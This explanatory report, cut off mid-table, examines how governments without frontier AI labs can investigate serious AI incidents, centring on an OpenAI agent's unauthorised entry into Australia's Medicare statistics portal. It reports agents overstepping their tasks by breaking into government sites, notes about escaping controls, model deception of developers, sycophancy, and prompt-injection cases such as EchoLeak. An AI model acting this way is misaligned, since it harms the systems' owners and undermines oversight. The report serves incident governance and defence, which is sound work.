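# Can governments without frontier AI laboratories investigate serious AI incidents?

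## What investigating an AI incident involves and which governments this concerns

Investigating an AI incident means establishing what an AI system did when it caused or enabled harm, why it did so, and which person, company or state should answer for it. The work draws on digital forensics (recovering, preserving and interpreting data so that it can serve as evidence) and accident investigation. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers keep the training records and much of the usage data that would explain a model's behaviour, but the people a model harms may live anywhere. A government whose hospital, bank or ministry is harmed may therefore have nobody within its borders whom it can order to explain the model.

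### What counts as a serious AI incident

A serious AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to grave harm to people, property, rights or essential services. Lawmakers and international bodies have written several formal definitions, and the differences between them help determine which events reach an authority.

One widely used wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define a serious AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

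- a death, or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment

The European Union's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, starts from "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and then gives nearly the same list as the OECD definition. Perset and Aranda, however, count harm from intentional misuse and from uses that the maker never planned. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would count only harm that arises when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, so a criminal misuse of a chatbot that was not reasonably foreseeable could meet the OECD's definition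 but not the Act's. The OECD definition also covers small events that add up to a serious one. The Act's text does not use the word "serious" for infringements of rights, but the Commission's draft would restore that threshold by limiting reports to infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale.

Under both definitions, a disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include facilities that must be physically rebuilt and patient records that cannot be reliably restored. On that reading, an attack that closed a hospital network for a week would not qualify as an infrastructure incident if staff then recovered everything from backups. It would qualify as a health incident if a patient died.

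Near misses fall outside both; the OECD classes them as "AI hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Such distinctions already matter in practice. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that a 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The distinctions are also awkward for investigators, who have to investigate an incident to find out how bad it was.

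### Misuse, failure, and agents that exceed their instructions

Different kinds of AI incidents need different inquiries. In some, people misuse AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a $25.6 million financial scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. In such a case, the police have a human offender to find. In other incidents, a deployed system fails while everyone uses it as intended. In one of the European Commission's examples, software wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

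An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, may also act beyond its instructions. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medicine spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, writes that the government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. OpenAI agents also accessed data on some US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

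These categories are not always distinct. An attacker can hijack somebody else's agent by hiding instructions in a web page or an email, a technique called prompt injection. A hijacked agent, a criminal's own agent and an agent that overreached could look much the same from the victim's server.

### Which governments

This question concerns governments outside the United States and China that have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction, which is most of the world's governments. Jurisdiction here means the practical power to compel a company to cooperate by searching its offices, questioning its engineers, or fining it if it refuses.

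Some countries are hard to classify as having or lacking a frontier laboratory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American, and British investigators might find that the records they want are in California. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which both build general-purpose models below the frontier. Either government could compel its own company, but OpenAI would still be a foreign company to it. Ireland hosts offices of several American developers but not the laboratories where they train their models. EU members also have a legal claim on foreign developers, because the AI Act binds companies that place AI systems on the EU market wherever those companies are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), but this claim gives them much less than custody of the developers' servers would.

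Which governments this concerns can also depend on the incident. The United States would be in roughly Portugal's position if a Chinese model caused the harm. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, there may be no company in any country with a record of its use.

These governments differ greatly in capacity. Australia has a signals intelligence agency with a large cyber security arm, a federal police force with its own forensic specialists, and close intelligence allies. Other states have cybercrime units with fewer than ten staff, which might have to drop most of their other cases to investigate a single AI incident. Money alone does not solve the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to supply, though they are writing mainly about EU institutions.

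### The steps of an investigation

An investigation has six steps: notice the incident, preserve the evidence, analyse it, obtain evidence that outsiders hold, attribute the incident, and act on the findings.

Noticing an AI incident can be hard because the victim sees the harm but often not the AI behind it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single actor can see every sign of an incident, since the signs may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build products on someone else's model. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

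Preservation has to follow quickly because the evidence decays, some of it much faster than the rest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine layers of evidence from most to least perishable. The first is the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. Next come the context window (the full text available to the model when it responded), network traffic in transit, the host machine's working memory, and the logs. These are followed by the store of documents that the system consults, the saved record of an agent's actions, the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the training data. For the most perishable layers, an investigator depends on recording that was already running when the incident happened.

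Agents make this harder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes describing an agent incident as a whole trajectory, the path of steps that led to the harm, and warns that the text someone used to manipulate an agent may not outlast the incident. Investigators need to cryptographically fingerprint whatever they save and keep a chain of custody, the record of who held each item and what they did to it. They can also tell others to preserve evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 US state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face breach, including notes that its agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

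What investigators can establish depends on their access to the AI system, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun show with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer has the weights and training data ("white-box" access) and traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm has its logs and prompts but not the model ("grey-box"). It can show that a corrupted document in its own store does not reproduce the behaviour, and it reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The outside regulator has only inputs and outputs ("black-box"). It can demonstrate that the assistant misbehaves systematically but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or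 in the inputs people gave it, and it later learns that the developer has already updated the model.

A government without a frontier developer usually starts in the same position as that regulator. The case is an illustration rather than data, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across a set of real investigations. Still, a different ranking of confidence seems very unlikely, given what each party has.

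So the investigator has to get outside evidence. In criminal cases, the formal route is mutual legal assistance, where one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. Otherwise, much depends on what the developer will volunteer, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard mechanism for such disclosure. They advise asking early, because every update to a model makes the original behaviour harder to reproduce. This step should therefore begin while the analysis at home is still under way.

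Attribution means saying which system, person, organisation or state was behind the incident, and with what confidence. For an AI incident, this involves asking both what produced the behaviour and who is responsible for that cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list possible technical causes, including poisoned training data, prompt injection, gradual drift in a model's behaviour and tampering in the supply chain. They also include cases where a model causes harm while working as built, without any attack.

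The government can then prosecute, order a fix, warn other users, seek compensation or protest to another state. These actions require evidence of very different strength. For example, reasonable suspicion is enough for a health ministry to warn hospitals, but not for a court to convict someone.

### Who holds which evidence

For most incidents, four parties hold the evidence. One of them is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use, which may or may not have developed the model.

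| Holder | What it typically has | How perishable it is | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Server and network logs, altered files, messages, records of the injury or loss | Depends on the victim's own settings; staff may destroy traces when they restore a service | What happened, when, and how much damage it did; seldom why |
| Deployer | User prompts, standing instructions to the model, request logs, document store, records of tool use, configuration | Changes for as long as the system keeps running | The sequence of inputs and actions; whether someone fed the system malicious text |
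| Developer | Weights, training data, change logs, safety monitoring records, and account records and conversation logs for models that it hosts | Weights and training records last; conversation logs may last weeks or not exist | Whether the cause lies in training; which model version acted; whose account it was |
| Cloud or telecoms company | Subscriber data (who holds an account), traffic data (when and from where it connected), sometimes content data (what someone wrote or sent) | Depends on national law and company policy | Who rented the machine or the line, and where the connection came from |

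For the governments discussed here, the victim is normally at home and the developer abroad, while the locations of the other two parties vary by case. This makes investigation harder because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe, the most durable evidence, which is often also the best at explaining a cause, tends to be the hardest for the party first affected to reach. A developer that runs its own agent is also the deployer, so a single foreign company may hold nearly all the evidence beyond the victim's own logs. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own hardware, the developer has no usage records to provide, and investigators have to rely on seizing computers.

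### What an investigator should ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the information an investigator needs to distinguish between possible causes of an incident. It draws on "human factors" methods from fields such as aviation, which treat an accident as the end of a chain that runs from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. The paper's chain for AI agents has three groups of causes.

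System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They are its training and feedback data, its learning methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). In May 2025, for instance, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

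Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular incident, such as a vague task, an agent with more access to a machine than it needs, or a web page containing a planted instruction.

Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that result from these conditions, and they are the most immediate cause of the harm. Ezell and colleagues sort them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and stress that these labels don't imply a human-like mind. In their example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or misunderstand subscriptions and so never bill customers a second time. It might also build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or leave out error handling.

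To test these possibilities an investigator needs three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** record every input and output of the model and of the components around it, with times and identifiers. They include the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The trace bears on all three groups of causes, although it does not always reflect how the model really arrived at its action.
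- **System documentation and access** cover the exact model version, how the developer trained it, what changed between versions, and, in severe cases, a chance to rerun the same version under the same conditions.
- **Information about tools** covers what the agent could reach, with whose permission, what it tried to do there, and which errors came back.

Ezell and colleagues expect an initial report to include only basic facts and redacted logs by default. Developers and deployers would keep the remaining sensitive information and provide it to investigators who ask.

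Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information was enough to establish that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These are different defects that may need different fixes, and telling them apart would require Microsoft's internal logs and reasoning traces. This is a limited test of the framework because it covers one case and uses only public sources, but it does show how little an outsider can conclude.

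The weak point is how long companies keep their logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a government's request takes three months to arrive, the company may still have the documentation but no longer have the logs.

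### Where the comparison with cybercrime helps and where it fails

Police have dealt for decades with crimes whose evidence sits on a foreign company's servers and disappears unless someone requests it in time, and they have had too few people who can interpret it. AI incidents present the same problems, and the shortage of specialists is probably worse. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that AI forensics lacks the standards, tools and trained investigators that already exist for examining disks and computer memory. States have had a treaty on cybercrime and electronic evidence, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, since 2001, and donors have spent about two decades helping poorer countries write the laws and train the people that such work requires. No comparable record exists for AI, so the cybercrime record is the natural place to look for evidence of what outside help can achieve.

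The comparison has limits because cybercrime law presupposes an offender, and an AI incident may have none. The Budapest Convention's offence of illegal access, for example, requires intent. If an AI agent enters a server that no human meant it to enter, prosecutors may struggle to identify a crime, and investigators may then be unable to use the powers and channels that depend on a suspected crime.

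The cause may also lie in training that took place long before the harm and in another country. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have combined to cause the fault. Examining a victim's computer could not have revealed this. Ezell and colleagues use the episode to show that the science of such causes is still preliminary.

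An examiner who seizes a disk can return to it a year later, but a model on a developer's servers may have changed or disappeared by then. Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it. Without one, outside investigators have to assume that the model they are examining is the one that caused the harm.

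An AI developer also differs from the email provider in an ordinary fraud case, which stores a suspect's messages but is not otherwise involved. The developer holds evidence about its own product and may be at fault, so an investigator has more reason to want the raw records rather than the company's summary of them.

### Criminal and safety investigations

A criminal investigation aims to establish whether someone committed an offence and to prove it to a court's standard, while a safety investigation aims to explain why harm occurred so that it does not happen again, whether or not anyone is to blame. In aviation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, keeps the two apart by making prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation.

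The separation matters in practice because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. They studied reporting rather than investigation, but the same reluctance seems likely in investigations. A developer that expects charges will probably let its lawyers decide what its engineers may disclose.

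This trade-off is sharp for governments without a frontier developer. A criminal investigation gives them compulsory powers at home and a formal channel abroad, but only if there is an offence to investigate. A safety inquiry needs no offender, and moderate confidence in its findings is enough, but outside the country it may have to rely mostly on the developer's goodwill. The framework of Ezell and colleagues is suited to safety inquiries, because it helps investigators find things to correct and would not by itself show a court who was at fault.

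Investigators may not know on the first day which kind of case they have, so it makes sense to preserve all evidence to the criminal standard from the start. They can relax that standard later, but they cannot repair a broken chain of custody. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both goals may need a separate system for each. A rich state can afford that, but where the whole cybercrime unit has fewer than ten people, the officers who ask a developer for candid help will often be the ones who would have to build the case against it.

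## The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Australia is about as well equipped to investigate an AI incident as a government without a frontier developer can expect to be, and in 2026 it had to investigate one. An agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. Services Australia found out 83 days later, when it read an email that OpenAI had sent almost 36 hours earlier to an inbox for tips from the public.

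On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages recording what happened next. Senator Fatima Payman had requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time, and the dates below follow that timeline.

### From access to disclosure

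OpenAI had given the agent a research task about medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. Then, between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, it got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data.

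| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the reported weakness is real | 87 |
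| 15 September | Staff confirm that it is | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts date the access to 18 June, as Albanese did when he announced the breach in New York (White, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). Both dates are right, because the access took place on 19 June in Australia, when it was still the afternoon of 18 June in New York. The 84 days in the title of Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) are probably counted from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

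### Who caused the delays

OpenAI and Services Australia share responsibility for the first 54 days of delay. OpenAI had records of its agent's actions but found the incident only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia missed the intrusion despite having a security operations centre that works around the clock. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

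OpenAI alone was responsible for the following 29 days. The period may have been longer, since the company recorded the incident on or before 12 August. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected. That is understandable, but only Services Australia could supply some of the missing facts, such as what else was on the server.

Responsibility for the next day and a half of delay is harder to assign. OpenAI reported its own agent's intrusion into a government system to an email address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia says it checks that inbox daily, which should have caught the email within 24 hours, so either Thursday's check missed it or no one checked that day.

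Australia was responsible for the delays from Friday afternoon onwards. Testing began on Monday, and on Tuesday staff confirmed the weakness with the help of penetration testers, who attack systems to find their flaws. The news then took until about Saturday, nine days after the email, to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator (who coordinates the response to major incidents) and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

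Those nine days probably made little difference to the portal, because staff had been hardening it since Monday. They mattered more for the rest of the inquiry, because the AI Safety Institute, presumably the body best able to work out what to ask OpenAI about the model, wasn't yet involved. The cyber security coordinator also couldn't warn other agencies to check their own systems. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported on the day of the announcement that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems.

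The government took about five more days to tell the public. The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The company could decide when Australians heard about an intrusion into their government's website.

The announcement came 97 days after the access. Australia knew nothing about the access for the first 83 of those days, so even a flawless response in Canberra could have shortened the delay by at most 14 days.

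### What the agent read and wrote

OpenAI said in its email, which ABC News later obtained, that the model had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in.

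Much of the portal's data is public. Novaknown points out that the portal exists to let anyone download aggregate health statistics anonymously, and suggests that the established facts are narrower than Albanese's word "hack" implies. The same article treats his statement that the agent had also written files to an internal server as an allegation, still under forensic investigation and missing from OpenAI's published account. But OpenAI had already admitted to one such file in its email two weeks earlier. For a while, the public saw an apparent dispute between a government and a company over something the company had conceded in writing. The useful question left for forensic work was whether the agent had written more files than the one OpenAI mentioned.

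The government became more confident over time that no personal information had been accessed. In September Albanese said that none "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). By 10 November he was calling the incident "minor" in terms of privacy and said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained no personal details, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting.

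The number of affected sites rose, however. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, some state and some federal.

The portal breach would probably not count as a serious AI incident under the OECD and EU definitions. Nobody died, no essential service suffered irreversible disruption, and there is no sign of a serious violation of rights. The breach was therefore a low-stakes test of investigative procedures.

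### What Services Australia could establish for itself

Once it had the email, Services Australia could do quite a lot without OpenAI. It tested the portal for the reported weakness and could fix it. It was also best placed to know what data the server held and what the server was connected to, which is probably better evidence on patient records than anything OpenAI could offer. If it still had server logs from June, it could compare them with OpenAI's account line by line.

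None of this would have identified the intruder. A server log might show an unusual series of requests and the address they came from, but not that an AI agent had sent them while researching medical spending. Only OpenAI knew that this agent lacked the usual safeguards, and only OpenAI could connect the intrusion to the failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare earlier that morning or to the other websites its agents had entered.

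Investigators would need the agent's activity logs, and especially its reasoning trace, to determine why it broke in instead of reporting that the data was not available. OpenAI controls these records, as well as the evidence of what happened to the data afterwards, including whether any of it ended up in the company's training material. Investigators could not trace what happened to the data by examining a server in Canberra.

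So Australian specialists could check OpenAI's explanation for themselves only if they received the logs, not just a description of them. OpenAI's email offered a briefing for Services Australia's security teams and "supporting evidence", but it is unclear what the company then handed over. The government's review describes OpenAI's engagement after the first notice as "constructive", which could cover anything from providing raw logs to holding a series of video calls.

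The role of the police is also unclear. The government commissioned its review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), and PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, name four other participants: the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Australian Federal Police are not on the list. In early October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says that by 10 November OpenAI was not going to face criminal penalties. The reports of these two developments don't mention officers interviewing anyone or seeking records. On the public evidence, Australia handled the breach mostly as a security and policy matter.

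### The auditors' earlier warning

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already found gaps in how Services Australia handled cyber incidents. In June 2024, GovTechReview's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the ANAO had rated the arrangements at Services Australia and AUSTRAC, the financial crime regulator, as "partly effective". The ANAO judged neither agency well placed to keep operating or recover after a significant incident.

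Several of the detailed findings are directly relevant to what happened two years later. Services Australia's strengths included a system that collects and analyses security logs and a systematic way of ranking its alerts. But the agency had set no time limits for triage and escalation, or for reporting incidents internally and externally. It had not defined how to conduct a cyber security investigation. It had no approach to preserving digital material about incidents, and no process for retrieving and analysing archived log data.

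The last gap could have done the most harm in this case. An agency that learns of an intrusion after 83 days will probably need its archive, because the recent logs its analysts watch daily may not go back that far. If staff had no procedure for managing evidence, they might have struggled to show a court that what they recovered was intact.

Services Australia agreed to all ten recommendations that concerned it, including those to set reporting timeframes and write procedures for investigations and for handling evidence. It is unclear how much of this it had done by September 2026, so the audit can't establish why the email took nine days to reach the centre of government. However, the delay looks very much like what happens when there is no deadline for escalation.

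### OpenAI's apology and testimony

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September in the United States (29 September in Australia). It acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better. The company set out stronger safeguards and support for Australia's cyber defences. It also offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour, whether malicious or unintentional. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company had also agreed to send Kwon before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

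Kwon appeared in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and said that the company's response "was not good enough". The main lesson he described was that OpenAI should tell affected parties early, even with partial information, and go through the right channels so that several parts of a government hear at once. These changes fairly directly address the 29-day delay in disclosure and the misdirected email, but not the 54 days that passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

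OpenAI has committed to searching its own records for possible incidents. It said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, and using around 7,000 dedicated chips, to have its AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. The effort seems serious, and few victim governments could match it even if they had the data. But OpenAI decides what to search for and which results count as incidents, and it relies on its own models to help. Kwon told the committee that the company had found no further cases involving Australian websites, but Australia has no obvious way to check this.

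Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, since other people might deliberately use agents for such intrusions. This advice may have been unwelcome from the company responsible, but the government had reached much the same view. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government had told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems.

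### The Rapid Review

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but released only the recommendations, and the Guardian reported that the findings remained unpublished. The full text, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, is now public.

The reviewers found both the timeliness and the method of OpenAI's first notice "inadequate". They want Australia to demand major improvements in how AI companies report incidents. They also concede that much depends on those companies, because AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do and how they behave. They therefore propose cooperation with industry, backed by requirements to share information promptly and in detail.

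The finding about the government's own procedures may be more useful to other countries. Australia had well-designed and well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but the reviewers concluded they were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in any important way, so nobody considered its wider implications for policy and regulation early on.

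The email described a "security vulnerability", and the people who read it treated it as one by checking the report and fixing the flaw. That response was correct but incomplete. There was little to escalate by the usual measures of a cyber incident, such as stolen records or interrupted services. But an AI company's own agent had broken in without anyone telling it to, and a triage process that ranks reports by technical damage would give that unusual fact little weight.

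The reviewers also found that technical agencies, other supporting agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator needed to share information better, so that decision-makers hear quickly about incidents of significant public interest. They added that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyber attacks, and that the lead agencies for those hazards should revisit their plans. Otherwise, a health or transport regulator might repeat Services Australia's experience with less technical help.

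Several recommendations try to reduce the dependence on companies abroad:

- The first proposes closer exchange with frontier developers, including secondments and technical placements, and engagement with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up for Australia.
- The second would encourage developers to base research, training and safety work in Australia, explicitly to increase the government's leverage.
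- The third asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting in ways its users did not intend).
- The fourth would explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident.

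Secondments could give Australia people who know how a developer's logs and training runs work, which is hard to learn from outside. They could also leave the government relying on the expertise of officials who have friends at the company under investigation or may later work there. The second recommendation comes closest to addressing the problem of jurisdiction, but its value depends on what a developer moves to Australia. Investigators could question a safety team in Sydney, but the team's presence would not give them the records of a model that the company trains elsewhere, as Ireland's experience shows.

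The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals do not set a rule or a start date, though ministers plan AI legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome a reporting regime. Even under a strict duty, OpenAI's deadline to report would have started only when it learned of the breach, unless the duty also required the company to look for breaches.

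### Would a crime have helped the investigation?

The review's terms of reference required it to consider whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. In response, its eighth recommendation gives options for changing the criminal law, including criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

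The second option depends on what the company did beforehand, so it doesn't require finding a guilty intention behind the agent's act. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the idea, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he says the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

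Such an offence would help an investigator by supplying the suspected crime that the formal channels require. But a prosecutor would have to prove what safeguards the company had, what its staff knew and what a reasonable developer would have done. Almost all the evidence on the first two points would be inside the company, so Australia would need more foreign evidence than it does for an ordinary hacking charge. The offence is also in tension with the fourth recommendation. A developer deciding whether to report a near miss would want to know whether the offence or the recommendation applied to it.

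### How far one case carries

Several circumstances helped Australia. OpenAI searched its records, admitted what it found and offered evidence. Albanese could complain directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kwon flew to Sydney for a hearing that the committee would have struggled to force him to attend. One company held nearly all the outside evidence, and no criminal was trying to hide. The case therefore gives little indication of how well Australia could investigate an incident involving a developer that refused to cooperate, or an open-weight model that an unidentified person had run on rented machines.

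The case is also weak evidence about detection in general, because a brief intrusion that breaks nothing is among the hardest to notice. Australian authorities would surely have noticed an agent that shut down a hospital, even if they took a while to learn that an agent was responsible. This case came to light because OpenAI went looking. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that his company had also looked and had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Nobody would count intrusions by agents whose operators never look for them.

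For poorer states, the comparison suggests that money matters more after the notice than before it. Australia's round-the-clock operations centre did not catch the breach, so a country without one would have done no worse at detecting it. The difference would have come on 11 September, when Services Australia had staff who could test OpenAI's claim about the server and confirm it within a few days. If a ministry with no such staff and nobody to call had read the email, it would have had to trust OpenAI's description of the ministry's own server.

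## How governments detect that AI was involved in a harm

Australia learned that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal when the developer wrote to tell the government. Without such a message, a government has to discover both the harm and AI's part in it. Complaints, network alarms and press reports often reveal the harm, but they reveal AI's involvement much less often.

### What the victim can see

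In a deepfake fraud, the victim sees or hears what the AI produced, which is a synthetic video, image or voice that imitates a real person. INTERPOL's *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026* describes an employee in Hong Kong who transferred US$25 million in February 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of the company's executives. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore nearly lost more than US$499,000 after a similar call. Once the real executives say they were not on the call, AI is the most likely explanation. But a convincing deepfake raises no suspicion during the call, so the victim may not have recorded it.

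The victim of a cyber intrusion has little evidence of whether the attacker used AI, because the commands that reach its server look much the same whether a person, a script or a model chose them. Speed is only a weak clue, because criminals already use automated tools that scan tens of thousands of systems per second, according to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a group linked to the Chinese state that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected the campaign. The best evidence of AI use was in the group's exchanges with the model, which Anthropic held and the victims did not. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, probably no outsider would have known that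 AI was involved.

An agent that overreaches may be harder still to notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said in its email that its model had made the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without a private account or password. Staff therefore had no stolen login to spot. They also had no complaints to investigate, because nobody had lost money. A filter might have caught the instructions, but analysts would probably have taken them for an ordinary attack. Some AI crawlers identify themselves in the label that software sends with each web request, but that label is voluntary and easy to change.

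### Victims' complaints

Complaints are the best source of information on AI that victims encounter directly. A victim can report a faked voice of a relative, or a face that didn't match its words. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes remote job interviews in which the applicant's lips and voice were out of sync and coughs came at the wrong moment.

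However, people can only complain if they know that someone has harmed them. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed.

They also have to notice the AI. The FBI began recording references to AI as a separate category in 2025, and counted 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in total, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so about 2% mentioned AI. The share varied a lot by type of crime:

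| Type of crime | All complaints, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
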